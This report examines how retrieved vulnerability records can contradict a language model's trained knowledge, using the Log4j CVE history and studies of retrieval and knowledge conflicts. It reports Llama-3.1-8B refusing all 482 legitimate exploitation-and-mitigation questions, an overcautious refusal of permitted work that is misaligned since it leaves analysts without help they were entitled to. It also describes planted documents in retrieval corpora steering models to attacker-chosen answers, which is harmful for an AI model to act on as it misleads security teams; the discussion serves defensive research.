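# When Retrieved Vulnerability Data Contradicts What a Language Model Learned in Training

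## How vulnerability facts change and how an assistant looks them up

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue or answer text. Security analysts use such models as assistants, asking whether a software flaw affects a given system, how serious it is and which release repairs it. The answer can come from what the model learned in training or from records that separate software fetches from databases and vendor pages when the question comes in. These sources can disagree because people keep correcting the facts about a vulnerability for weeks or years after first publishing them, while a model's training stops on a particular day. Using the wrong source can leave a company running software that an attacker can take over.

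### What a vulnerability record contains

Security teams share one catalogue of publicly disclosed flaws, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors it and the MITRE Corporation maintains it. Each flaw has an identifier, such as CVE-2021-44228, and a public entry called the CVE record. An authorised organisation, often the software's vendor, writes the record. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which copies each new record within about an hour, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026). NIST's analysts then add severity scores, product lists and other details, a step they call enrichment. Vendors and databases also publish advisories, notices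 that tell users which versions a flaw affects, how severe it is and what to install.

CVE-2021-44228 is a flaw in Log4j, a library that many Java programs use to write their logs. Its record, the CVE Program's *CVE-2021-44228* (2021), contains a prose description, a machine-readable list of affected and unaffected versions, and a severity score of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. To score a flaw, a person judges whether the attack works over a network, how difficult it is, and whether it needs a login or a victim's cooperation. They also judge how badly it damages the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data, and whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component. People make these judgements differently. When the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General had its own evaluators score vulnerabilities independently, their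 scores were consistent 12 percent of the time. NIST replied that its analysts train for several months and double-check every score.

Exploitation status records whether anyone is using the flaw in real attacks. CISA keeps a catalogue of exploited flaws and added CVE-2021-44228 on 10 December 2021, the day the CVE record was published.

The identifier is the only one of these fields that doesn't change. *The Distributed Open-Source Vulnerability Ecosystem* (2026) describes how maintainers extend descriptions, refine version ranges, add references and revise assessments. The Log4j record has an update timestamp from October 2025, almost four years after it was published.

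### The fix that needed fixing

Log4j used to expand placeholders inside the messages it logged. Some placeholders made the library contact another server through a Java interface called JNDI, and it would load and run code from that server. Anyone who could get text of their choosing into a log could therefore run programs on the machine. The first fix was version 2.15.0. (Version numbers here are those for Java 8 and later; older Java lines had their own releases.)

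The fix was incomplete. In certain non-default configurations, an attacker could still get a malicious lookup through, and this flaw received its own identifier, CVE-2021-45046. Version 2.16.0 followed on 13 December. In a notice that month, Apache, the foundation behind Log4j, recommended 2.16.0 and described the remaining flaw as denial of service, meaning an attacker could crash the program but not take it over.

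Apache revised that assessment too after researchers found further exploits against 2.15.0. It changed the title of CVE-2021-45046 from denial of service to remote code execution and raised its score from 3.7 to 9.0. The score still described an attack over the network, with high difficulty and no login required. The rated damage rose from a low impact on availability alone to a high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability, with effects beyond the vulnerable component. Apache had also told people who could not upgrade to switch lookups off with a setting, but it later listed that measure as discredited because other routes to the flaw remained open.

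According to its change log, NVD's *CVE-2021-45046* still described the flaw as denial of service on 15 December, but as remote code execution by 20 December. Its product list first gave the affected range as versions before 2.15.0, which wrongly left out 2.15.0 itself, the release that contained the flaw. A scanner relying on that list would have failed to flag 2.15.0. The corrected range runs up to, but excludes, 2.16.0.

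Bitnami, a company that packages open-source software, dates version 2.17.0 to 17 December in its *Security Notices*. That release fixed CVE-2021-45105, another flaw that could cause a crash. Apache scores it at 5.9, while Bitnami lists it at 7.5. Version 2.17.1 then fixed CVE-2021-44832, which an attacker can exploit only if they can change the logging configuration.

The documents differ on which version fixes CVE-2021-44228. Arch Linux's *CVE-2021-44228* (2021) preserves the description as it stood on 12 December. Apache's *Security* page is the current advisory, and an earlier edition in Apache's source repository has different version numbers.

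| Document | Affected versions end at | Release that ends the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Arch Linux, 12 December 2021 | 2.14.1 | 2.15.0 |
| Apache, notice of December 2021 | 2.14.1 | 2.16.0 recommended |
| Apache, earlier security page | just before 2.17.0 | 2.17.0 |
| CVE Program, description field | 2.15.0 | 2.16.0 |
| CVE Program, version field | just before 2.15.0 | 2.15.0 |
| Apache, current security page | just before 2.15.0 | 2.15.0 |

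All of these are genuine, and two of the conflicting answers are in the same record. They conflict partly because "fixes" is ambiguous. Version 2.15.0 is a defensible answer if the question is which release addressed the vulnerability filed under this identifier, but a bad one if the analyst wants to know what to install, because 2.15.0 is vulnerable to CVE-2021-45046, which is scored 9.0. For deciding what to install, the earlier Apache page, which lists 2.17.0, is more useful than the current one.

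A newer version of a page is not always more accurate. The older Apache page lists 2.17.1 as the fix for CVE-2021-44832 and 2.17.0 as an affected version, while the current page lists 2.17.0 as the fix. The older page describes the change made in 2.17.1, so the current number looks like a mistake. Apache has also had to correct its information about fixes since December 2021. On its current page, the 2025 entry for CVE-2025-68161 states that version 2.25.3 "fully addresses this issue", but a 2026 entry higher on the same page, CVE-2026-34477, describes that fix as incomplete.

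### How many records change

*Tug-of-War within A Decade* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct count. Of over 200,000 vulnerabilities from the past decade, more than 30,000, or about one in seven, have since been changed or updated. The count includes every kind of change, and many are trivial. For example, much of the NVD's log for CVE-2021-45046 consists of new links and lists of Siemens products. The share of records in which someone corrected a version range or severity score must be smaller, but the paper does not report it separately.

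There is no official figure to use instead of theirs. When NIST (2026) announced new rules for the NVD, it reported that submissions grew 263 percent between 2020 and 2025 but gave no total for altered records. The number of records with the NVD status "Modified After Enrichment" is not a good substitute, because it mixes real corrections with old records that NIST had set aside. In April 2026, NIST gave that status to every record it had marked as deferred the year before.

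Another change in the same announcement affects retrieval more directly. NIST used to reanalyse every enriched record that someone later modified. It now does so only on request or when it knows that a modification materially affects the data it added. NVD's *Vulnerability Status* page warns that the added data on records modified after enrichment may need amendment. A vendor can therefore correct a description while the NVD's product list stays unchanged, and an assistant that fetches the page receives both.

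The volume of new records makes the upkeep harder. In *Data Dashboard*, Poleg counted 9,919 new CVE records in July 2026, up from 3,933 a year earlier, but cautioned that the number measures reporting activity, not how insecure software is. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General projected in May that the total for 2026 would pass 60,000, and July's count is about a sixth of that. The backlog of records awaiting enrichment had already grown from about 13,000 in June 2024 to over 27,000 by the end of 2025.

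*The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026), however, finds that the CVSS answers different sources give for the same flaw were closer together after January 2025. Descriptions have also become longer. The share with ten words or fewer fell from over 20 percent to 2.4 percent, and longer descriptions are associated with smaller disagreements.

### What the model brings from training

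Trained-in knowledge, also called parametric knowledge, is what a model can state from its weights without a retrieved document. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stop changing when training ends. The training cutoff is the date after which nothing entered the training data. Zhou and colleagues point out that retraining is expensive while the CVE database changes by the hour, so a model is always somewhat behind.

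A model whose training data ended on 12 December 2021 could have learned that version 2.15.0 fixes Log4j, but not that Apache later revised that advice. A later cutoff helps, but it does not guarantee that the model will reproduce the corrected advice. The pages from that first weekend remained available after the revision, so a model trained years later may have been trained on both the early notices and the corrections.

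An assistant needs to look up vulnerabilities because the model's training data doesn't cover those published after its cutoff. Fayyazi, Zuzak and Yang (2025) also note in *LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA)* that the CVE list has grown past 300,000 entries since 1999 and that no model contains explicit knowledge of them all.

### From question to answer

Assistants usually look things up through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model along with the question. Before anyone asks a question, the builder downloads records and advisories, splits them into passages and indexes the passages for search. If each CVE entry on Apache's page becomes its own passage, a search for the older identifier could return the 2025 entry, with its "fully addresses" claim, without the 2026 entry that contradicts it.

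Now the analyst types the query: which version fixes CVE-2021-44228? A retriever scores every passage against it. One method, vector search, turns the query and each passage into lists of numbers, arranged so that texts on similar subjects lie close together. This works poorly for identifiers on their own, because neighbouring CVE numbers often have very similar content, and Zhou and colleagues report that ordinary RAG systems mix them up. Keyword search does better here. The common formula, BM25, gives each query word a weight of

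ln( (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) + 1 )

where N is the number of passages in the collection and n the number that contain the word. Suppose there are 200,000 passages. If five contain the identifier, its weight is about 10.5. If half of them contain the word "version", its weight is about 0.7. The full score also takes account of how often the word occurs in the passage and how long the passage is. The identifier dominates, which is what the analyst wants.

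That formula does not account for whether a passage is true or when it was written. A passage from 12 December 2021 that contains the right identifier can score as high as the current advisory. So can a planted document, which an attacker places where the retriever will find it so that the model gives a false answer that the attacker chose.

The retriever keeps the k highest-scoring passages, the "top k", where k is perhaps five or ten. The software then combines instructions, the retrieved passages and the analyst's question into a single text called the prompt. The passages don't include dates or sources unless the builder adds them. The model processes the whole prompt and generates its answer one word or part of a word at a time.

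The weights a model uses to read retrieved passages also hold whatever it learned about Log4j in training, so both the passages and that earlier knowledge can shape its answer. Fayyazi and colleagues warn that irrelevant, incomplete or incorrect passages can lead a model to invent mitigation steps.

### Three kinds of conflict

A knowledge conflict is a disagreement among the sources of an answer. It takes three forms.

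A conflict between document and memory occurs when the supplied passage differs from what the model learned in training. For example, a model may have learned "2.15.0" and then receive the Apache page with 2.17.0.

In a conflict of document against document, the passages disagree with one another. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, test for this by answering the question from each passage alone. If any two answers differ, there is a conflict. By that test the Log4j table shows a conflict, with three different releases. Liu and colleagues used general factual questions that have a single right answer, with up to ten Google results for each, and found conflicts in about 25 percent of them. The results for those questions supported 2.47 different answers on average. The people who judged these cases most often sided with the majority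 of the pages, and fewer went by the date. Siding with the majority would be risky for a corrected advisory, one whose earlier content was wrong or incomplete and has since been replaced, because copies of the old version may well outnumber the new one.

A model's memory can also be inconsistent. A model trained on both the early and the late Log4j pages may answer 2.15.0 to one wording of the question and 2.17.0 to another, even with no document involved. An experimenter who wants to compare a document with a model's memory must therefore first check whether the model gives the same answer across different wordings.

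### Two ways to be wrong

For a single document and a stable memory there are four possible cases.

| | Document right | Document wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory right** | Either source gives a correct answer | Following the document gives a wrong answer: the planted-document error, if an attacker wrote it |
| **Memory wrong** | Following memory gives a wrong answer: the stale-memory error | Neither source gives a correct answer, and the model would do best to express doubt |

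In a planted-document error, the model accepts a false claim from a document that an attacker planted. A legitimate but outdated page, such as Apache's notice recommending Log4j 2.16.0, can mislead a model in the same way. In a stale-memory error, the model repeats an outdated fact from training even though the prompt contains a newer, correct document.

Always favoring one source prevents only one of the two errors. A model that always follows the retrieved document avoids the stale-memory error but accepts every planted page it retrieves. Relying on training instead protects it from planted pages, but it then keeps recommending 2.15.0. The two situations can look the same to the model, because in both the prompt contains a different version number from the one it learned, and the text of an advisory alone does not show whether Apache wrote it.

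## Three views of which source should win

Whoever builds an assistant therefore has to decide in advance how the model should treat a passage that contradicts what it learned. They can influence this by putting instructions in the prompt, training the model further, or adding software that compares the sources before the model answers. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct method, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal state while it processes the prompt. This moves the answer towards the model's own knowledge or, with the sign reversed, towards the supplied text. Researchers have defended three answers to the question of which source should win.

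### The retrieved record should win

The first argument for following the retrieved record is that CVE data changes faster than anyone can retrain a large model. *AutoPatch* (2025), which presents a system for repairing vulnerable code, puts the number of reported CVEs for the Linux kernel alone at 8,093. When someone corrects a record, every assistant that fetches it afterwards gets the correction. Changing one version number in the weights of every model already in use is harder.

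Even a freshly trained model's training would not cover every CVE. For a CVE missing from its training, the model may generate a plausible but invented fix version, so the only alternative to the retrieved record is a guess.

An analyst can also check an answer against a retrieved record in a way that isn't possible with a model's memory. *ProveRAG* (Fayyazi, Hoyos Trueba and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that follows the route a human analyst would take. It reads the vulnerability's NVD page, then the matching entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of general types of software flaw, and then the pages that the NVD links to. The model summarises whatever bears on exploitation or mitigation and writes its answer from those summaries. It then compares the answer with the sources and shows the analyst which passages support it, which claims have no support and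 what the answer left out.

Many designers of security tools have adopted this approach. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) describes rapid growth in retrieval systems that look for flaws in source code. *ReVul-CoT* (2025), a system for estimating severity, relies on the NVD and CWE as trusted sources. Google connected its security model Sec-Gemini v1 to OSV, its database of open-source vulnerabilities, and to threat intelligence from Mandiant, a security firm it owns.

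In *Tug-of-War within A Decade*, Zhou and colleagues go further and train a model on old and new versions of the same records so that it prefers the new ones. They take both versions from the NVD and the CVE Program, because many other sources lack authority and lag behind the official ones. This restriction makes the view easier to defend. With it, the view is only that the current official record should win, rather than any page a search returns. It also leaves whoever chooses the corpus, the collection that the retriever searches, responsible for keeping false documents out.

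Official records can be wrong too, as the NVD's early product list for CVE-2021-45046 was. An answer that repeated the mistake would have matched the NVD page, so a comparison like ProveRAG's would have caught the error only if one of the linked pages gave the right version range. Fayyazi and colleagues warn in their later work on LEA against relying blindly on language models and retrieval.

If this view is right, models without documents should do badly on specific vulnerabilities, including old ones. Once a correct record is in the prompt, most of the remaining errors should be stale-memory errors, and pushing the model to trust the document should remove them with few drawbacks. The view would be doubtful if models were often right where the retrieved passage was wrong, or if attackers could easily get pages into the collections that real assistants search.

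### The model's own knowledge should act as a check

Many assistants search more than official databases. News of a new vulnerability often appears first in blog posts, code repositories and forum threads, where outsiders can publish. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can edit Wikipedia pages or publish fake articles. *Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) argues that bad passages may be inevitable even without an attacker, because collections contain errors, retrievers are not fully reliable and some questions are hard to search for.

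According to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a planted document works only if the retriever ranks it among the top k passages and its content then overrides what the model learned in training. A system that always follows the retrieved record removes the second barrier, which supporters of a memory check want to keep.

Their main argument is that the model's knowledge doesn't come from the retriever. Wang, Wan and colleagues describe it as reflecting the consensus of very large training data, which a page planted by an attacker last week can't have altered. In both Astute RAG and TrustRAG, the model writes out what it knows about the question and compares that with the retrieved passages before answering. Some earlier defences instead relied on a majority among the passages. The *TrustRAG* paper objects that an attacker can plant more documents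 than there are genuine ones. Using the model's own knowledge gives it something to compare the passages with even when all of them are false.

The model may not need to remember the particular CVE for this to work. If it has learned how Log4j's lookups load code from another server, it could spot the error in a page that calls the flaw harmless, even if it can't recall which release fixed it.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, give the idea a general form, which they call situated faithfulness. The model should weigh its confidence in the document against its confidence in its own answer. To measure this, they ask each question twice, once with a true document and once with a false one, and average the results:

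SF = (Acc_t + Acc_f) / 2

Acc_t is the share of correct answers when the document is true, and Acc_f is the share when it is false. A false document doesn't supply the right answer, so Acc_f can't exceed p, the share of questions the model answers correctly without a document. SF therefore can't exceed (1 + p) / 2. A model that always follows the document scores 0.5 at best, so a perfect check can add at most p / 2, which is 0.45 when p is 0.9 and 0.05 when p is 0.1.

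That score gives true and false documents equal weight, but in most real collections false ones are presumably much rarer. Suppose 1 percent of the retrieved documents are false and the model knows half the answers. A perfect check would then prevent wrong answers to 0.5 percent of all questions. The gain would disappear if the model also rejected about 0.5 percent of the true documents and answered those questions wrongly. But averages understate the danger from an attacker, because an attacker picks the questions that matter.

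Corrected advisories are the hardest case for a memory check. Much of the text about a vulnerability may predate the correction, and a model can have high confidence in "2.15.0" because so many pages repeated it in December 2021. A conflict between the model's answer and the newer advisory would then suggest that the model is out of date.

If memory is a useful check on retrieved data, models should resist false claims about famous vulnerabilities more than false claims about obscure ones, and models that know more should resist more false claims. The view would lose support if models knew few individual records, followed false documents about facts they did know, or rejected true corrections about as often as false ones.

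### Neither source deserves trust as such

The remaining view focuses on cases such as a vulnerability disclosed last week, which was not in the model's training data and may be covered by only one retrievable page. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists three problems with retrieved text: its origin is uncertain, it sits in the same prompt as the developer's instructions, and systems often treat it as evidence even when it is stale or comes from an attacker.

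In *AuthRank* (2026), Jia, Ramesh and colleagues argue that inspecting a report's content can fail when the threat is new, because completely new facts are hard to verify and attackers can copy the format, vocabulary and style of a real report. They propose judging a claim by where it originated and how it spreads through other documents, much as a search engine ranks a page by the pages that link to it.

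Park, Choi and Nam (2026), in *Poisoned Playbooks*, ask what could prove a claim wrong. They study security agents, models that use tools and act on what they retrieve, so a false claim can lead to a wrong action as well as a wrong statement. An agent can check some claims against the code or configuration files it has, and others only against the model's general knowledge. It can check some against neither, such as a claim about how a database engine behaves on a server the agent can't examine. If a plan depends mainly on a claim the agent can't check, Park and colleagues recommend that the system look for more evidence or refer the decision to a person, and that it present the plan as provisional rather than carry it out on its own.

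An earlier version of this position leaves the choice to the user. *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) argues that a model should not rely solely on either source. It should notice the conflict, locate the part of the text that causes it and give a separate answer from each source. For Log4j, that would mean reporting 2.15.0 from memory and 2.16.0 from Apache's notice, and pointing out that they differ. This helps an analyst who can judge between the two, but other readers would also need to know who published each claim and when.

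Supporters of this view acknowledge that caution can also exclude accurate reports. AuthRank gives low scores to both planted pages and genuine first reports by unknown researchers because nothing else in the collection supports them. Park and colleagues note that restricting an agent to established sources may be acceptable for an old flaw like the one in Log4j, but it makes the agent less useful for new vulnerabilities, for which it most needs fresh information.

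A reputable publisher can also be wrong. Apache's current security page appears to contain a mistake in the fix it lists for CVE-2021-44832. A reader could find the mistake by checking a second source or the code, but not by checking who published the page.

If this view is right, false claims should mislead a model mainly where nothing available contradicts them, and using a more capable model should not help much in those cases. Telling the model who published a passage, and when, should improve its answers. The case for checking publishers would be weaker if models could reliably spot planted documents from their wording, or if attackers could easily fake a publisher's identity. A provisional label would also not help much if nearly every new vulnerability had one, because analysts would probably learn to ignore it.

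### Where the views part

The table shows what an assistant would do under each rule if the rule worked as its supporters intend.

| Case | Follow the record | Check it against memory | Check publisher and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache corrects a fix version that the model learned in training | Gives the new version | May keep the old version if the model is confident | Gives the new version, because Apache published it |
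| An unknown author posts a false fix version for a famous flaw | Repeats it if the page is in the corpus | Rejects it | Rejects it, because Apache's advisory disagrees |
| An unknown author posts a false claim about a flaw disclosed after the training cutoff | Repeats it if the page is in the corpus | Usually accepts it, with nothing to compare | Marks it as provisional |
| An unknown author posts the first true report of a new flaw | Repeats it if the page is in the corpus | Usually accepts it, with nothing to compare | Marks it as provisional |

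The entries for the last two cases are identical, although one report is false and the other is true. None of the rules separates them. Whether it is better to accept both or doubt both depends on how common each kind of report is and how much damage each mistake does.

Much of the rest of the disagreement comes down to five questions that experiments can address:

1. **Do models know individual vulnerabilities?** This is the value of p in the formula above, measured on CVE records. If it is low, a memory check can rescue few answers and the argument for following the record becomes stronger. General knowledge of how software works might still expose some false claims.

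2. **What makes a model yield to a document?** A model can know a fact and still repeat a passage that contradicts it. A memory check works only if the model gives way when it is ignorant and stands firm when it is right. Its behaviour might instead depend on how a passage is worded, how many passages agree, or whether the model stated its own answer first.

3. **How much does one planted document achieve?** If an attacker has to flood a collection with copies, the people who maintain it have a better chance of noticing. If one page is enough, then following whatever the retriever returns is dangerous wherever outsiders can publish.

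4. **How often does old knowledge block a true correction?** Zhou and colleagues' training method in *Tug-of-War within A Decade* is worth its cost only if models often cling to outdated records. Frequent stale-memory errors would also be bad news for anyone who wants to give memory a larger say.

5. **Can a defence stop false corrections without stopping true ones?** A system that rejects every surprising claim will have an excellent record against attackers, and it will also reject Apache's revision of the Log4j advice. To judge a defence, one needs to know how many false claims it blocks and how many true corrections it blocks along with them.

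## Whether models know individual vulnerabilities

An advisory can conflict with a model's memory only if the model learned something in training about the vulnerability it describes. Researchers have tested recall by giving a model only an identifier, and by showing it vulnerable code and asking for the identifier.

### Starting from the identifier

*Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations* (Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT on 100 real CVE identifiers picked at random from GitHub's advisory database, asking for the affected product, severity, weakness type, date and description. One evaluator compared each description with the real advisory and rated 95 totally different, three quite different and two somewhat different.

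The researchers also invented 100 identifiers in the right format and checked that the NVD had no entry for them. ChatGPT wrote believable advisories for 97 of these, compared with 96 of the real ones. When the researchers asked it whether the invented identifiers were real, it flagged none as fake.

These tests ran between April and June 2024. The prompt made ChatGPT more likely to invent answers because it required the model to fill in every field and return nothing else, which left little room for "I don't know". That doesn't explain why the model also failed when asked directly about the fakes.

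*Refusing the Impossible* (2026), which tested 17 models on requests involving nonexistent software, suggests why fake identifiers fool language models so well. The models made something up on 94 percent of prompts that named a nonexistent package for npm, the JavaScript package registry, but on only 14 percent of prompts that misspelled a real package's name. The wording of the request predicted the outcome more than twice as well as the choice of model. A made-up CVE number resembles the name of a nonexistent package because nothing in it looks wrong.

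Scores on yes-or-no questions can also overstate what a model knows about individual vulnerabilities. *Adapting Large Language Models to Emerging Cybersecurity using Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a test in which Llama-3-8B judged whether statements about particular CVEs were true. Without documents, it answered "false" every time and scored 59.2 percent because that share of the statements was false. With basic retrieval, its score fell to 57.6 percent. In one case, the model had three retrieved documents and still rejected a correct statement about which versions of Firefox for iOS a flaw affected.

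The fullest test of vulnerabilities published after the training cutoff is the baseline in the ProveRAG study. The study took 482 critical CVEs from the first seven months of 2024 and asked gpt-4o-mini, whose training data ended in 2023, how an attacker could exploit each one and how to mitigate it.

| What the model received | Correct on exploitation | Correct on mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier only | 51 of 482 | 29 of 482 |
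| Passages from the NVD page | 481 of 482 | 139 of 482 |
| Summaries of the NVD page, CWE entry and linked pages | 476 of 482 | 379 of 482 |

The NVD page was enough for almost every exploitation question, but NVD pages contain little about mitigation.

In the first row, gpt-4o-mini graded its own answers against the NVD and CWE pages and labelled 400 of the exploitation answers as hallucinations. One of them concerned CVE-2024-0338, a buffer overflow in the web-server package XAMPP. The model had written only that attackers could exploit a flaw to gain access or manipulate data. That answer is useless but contains no invented facts, so the 400 include empty answers as well as false ones. Most of the 51 answers labelled correct were probably general statements that happened to fit, because the model could hardly have learned these records in training.

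The researchers ran the same baseline on Llama-3.1-8B, which refused all 482 questions, responding that it could not explain how to exploit vulnerabilities. Its score of zero therefore does not measure its knowledge of vulnerabilities.

### Starting from the code

In *OmniVul*, Kandalam, Duong and colleagues tested five larger models on flaws in the Linux kernel. They showed each model the vulnerable code, the file names and the faulty behaviour to expect, and asked for the five most likely CVE identifiers, in order. They then repeated the test with the top five results of a web search added to the prompt.

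| Model | First answer correct, no search | Correct answer among five, no search | First answer correct, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 22.1% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.6% | 5.8% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.8% | 5.8% | 46.9% |
| Llama 3.3 | 1.5% | 2.9% | 43.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 47.4% |

The researchers chose these 400 or so CVEs because they had the most patches, exploits and public discussion, so a random sample of kernel flaws would probably have produced lower scores. With search, the models scored within eight points of one another, which suggests the search results mattered more than what each model remembered.

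Identifying a CVE number from code is harder than what most analysts ask of a model, though. A model might know what CVE-2021-44228 is and still fail to recognise the faulty lines of Log4j. In a test by Abdullah's team, ChatGPT returned the right identifier 94 times out of 100 when given the text of a real advisory, but it could not describe the flaw when given the identifier. It may have copied some of those identifiers, because the sample advisory printed in the team's paper has the identifier on its first line.

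Kandalam and colleagues next asked 23 questions about each CVE that a model had identified correctly, again with search results in the prompt. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 5. Scores for the root cause ran from 3.95 to 4.65. The models did worst on the patched versions, one of the facts an analyst most needs, with scores from 1.55 to 1.83. OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, did better than Claude on most questions but still did poorly on patch dates and versions. The scores may exaggerate the problem a little, because GPT-4o wrote the reference answers from retrieved documents, and kernel developers often put one fix into several release lines, so a question about the patched version can have more than one right answer.

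### Knowing the kind of flaw

Models do much better at classifying flaws by type of weakness. *CTI-Bench*, a set of security tests, includes a task in which a model assigns a CVE to its category in the CWE catalogue. *Fine-tuning RoBERTa for CVE-to-CWE Classification* (2026) lists scores of 72.0 percent for GPT-4 and roughly 86 percent for Google's Sec-Gemini v1, the second figure read off a published chart.

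These scores measure how well a model can classify a flaw from its description, rather than how well it recalls CVE records. As *CTIConnect* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the task, the model receives the CVE's description and has to name the weakness behind it, so the prompt already contains the facts about the flaw. The RoBERTa paper provides good evidence that the task needs little memory of individual records. Its model has only 125 million weights, and its training data excluded all 2,000 CVEs in the test, yet it performed about as well as general-purpose models 64 times its size.

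The same goes for severity. *From Description to Score* (2025) removed the identifiers before asking models to score each flaw, to make memorised scores harder to repeat. Accuracy fell when the description left out facts such as whether an attacker needs a login. A model that had memorised the official scores should have depended less on those details, though the study could not rule out that the models had seen some of the records.

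A model can choose the wrong category because the description it is given lacks detail. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026) gives the example of CVE-2024-0149, a flaw in an Nvidia driver. The NVD lists it as an out-of-bounds read, meaning that the program reads memory it shouldn't, but the description mentions only unauthorised access to files and limited information disclosure. The model chose "exposure of sensitive information", which the description supports. An NVD analyst can find more detail in the vendor's advisory.

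Models do know about general types of weakness. Llama-3-8B, which answered "false" to every question about individual CVEs, scored 85.4 percent without retrieval on questions about weakness types. This suggests that a model might catch a false claim that conflicts with how a type of attack works. This general knowledge doesn't help with a false version number, because a model can't work out from how SQL injection works whether a vendor fixed a particular flaw in release 5.2 or 5.3.

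### When the retriever fetches another vulnerability

Because the model recalls so little, it depends on the retriever to find the right record. But Zhou and colleagues found that ordinary retrieval mixes up neighbouring identifiers, which can belong to unrelated products.

Leaving the identifier out of the query creates other problems. *HackerSignal* (2026) examines searches over 340,536 NVD descriptions and finds three common causes of failure. Some queries describe an attack so generically that many CVEs match, others name a product version that the NVD description omits, and others use the vulnerability's nickname. An analyst who searches for "Log4Shell", the popular name for CVE-2021-44228, may miss the record because the NVD entry doesn't use that name.

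The same researchers took 1,964 hacker forum posts that cited a CVE, hid the identifier and tried to find the matching record. They scored each search as 1 divided by the position of the correct record, so tenth place earns 0.1. The best method averaged 0.078, compared with 0.711 on queries from more structured sources. Almost a third of the posts were mostly in Cyrillic script, which made the task harder.

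A model could in principle notice that a record concerns a different flaw from the one in question. *ChatNVD* (2024) prints an exchange in which a model, asked about CVE-2016-9733, replied that the supplied data had no information about it and covered only flaws in an IBM product. But this is a single exchange, and Fayyazi, Zuzak and Yang's LEA study (2025) found the opposite.

The researchers tested three open models on 500 CVEs from 2016 to 2025. They compared the models' answers without a document to their answers after valid, generic or wrong retrieval. In the wrong condition, the model received the text of a different CVE. For example, CVE-2024-5756 is a flaw in a plugin for the website software WordPress. Without a document, Gemma-3-27B described it as a flaw in VMware ESXi, which runs virtual machines on servers. When the researchers supplied another CVE's text, the model presented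 that flaw as CVE-2024-5756.

In this case, the model had no correct memory for the wrong text to override. It had made up its VMware answer, and with the supplied text it instead described a real flaw under the wrong number. The second answer is probably harder for an analyst to catch, because it matches a genuine document in every detail except the identifier.

Giving a model the record does seem to reduce invention. In *Beyond the Syntax* (2026), models wrote rules for software that watches network traffic for attacks, and the rate of invented details was negligible when the prompt was based on CVE data. But a CVE reference counted as invented only if it had no link to the supplied text, so the measure would not have caught a model that faithfully used the wrong record.

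### What LEA measures

LEA estimates how much of an answer came from the retrieved document and how much from the model's own knowledge. A model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. LEA stacks these vectors as the rows of a matrix and uses the matrix's rank, which is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row can be made by scaling and adding the others.

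For each token in the answer, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Take the matrix Q, which has one row for each token of the question. Add the answer token as a new row. If the rank stays the same, the question already accounts for the token.
2. If the rank rises, the token is new relative to the question. Add the document's tokens to Q and test the answer token again.
3. If the rank now stays the same, the document accounts for the token. If it rises again, neither text does, and LEA attributes the token to the model's own knowledge.

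The shares of tokens in each group describe the whole answer. Fayyazi, Zuzak and Yang used these shares to distinguish valid retrieval from generic or absent retrieval with 93 to 97 percent test accuracy. But wrong retrieval produced nearly the same shares as valid retrieval, so an analyst can't conclude from a high document share that the document was about the right vulnerability.

The arithmetic also raises a question about what the shares mean, though this objection is not a finding of the LEA study. At layer 0, before the model has processed the text, every token has a fixed vector from a lookup table. If a token appears in both the document and the answer, its two rows are identical and the second adds no rank. If it appears only in the answer, its vector will almost certainly add rank, because a large model's vectors have thousands of numbers each and a few hundred other vectors are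 very unlikely to combine into exactly that one. So at this layer the rank test effectively checks whether the token has already appeared.

Suppose the question is "Which release repairs this flaw", the document reads "Upgrade Log4j to 2.16.0", and the model answers "Upgrade Log4j to 2.15.0". If we simplify by counting each word and version number as one token, the question has rank 5, and the question and document together have rank 9.

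| Answer token | Added to the question | Added to question and document | Attributed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade | 5 → 6 | 9 → 9 | Document |
| Log4j | 5 → 6 | 9 → 9 | Document |
| to | 5 → 6 | 9 → 9 | Document |
| 2.15.0 | 5 → 6 | 9 → 10 | Model's knowledge |

By this count, 75 percent of the answer came from the document, even though the model did not follow the document on the only point that matters and made a stale-memory error. The count is even more misleading if the tokenizer splits version numbers into single digits and dots, because only the digit 5 is new and eight of the nine tokens are attributed to the document.

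The count can also mislead when the answer is right. Suppose the model learned 2.16.0 in training and would have answered "Upgrade Log4j to 2.16.0" without any document. That answer would still be counted as coming 100 percent from the document. To find out whether the document caused the answer, an experimenter has to change the document, for example by replacing the version number, and see whether the answer changes.

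Word overlap would also explain both of the study's main results. An answer based on a specific record repeats the record's product names and technical terms, while generic text contains fewer such terms. An answer based on the wrong record repeats that record's terms just as often.

The objection is weaker at later layers, where the same token has different vectors depending on the words before it. Exact rank is still a poor test there, because almost every token would count as new unless the experimenter sets a tolerance for small differences.

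### Famous, obscure and recent vulnerabilities

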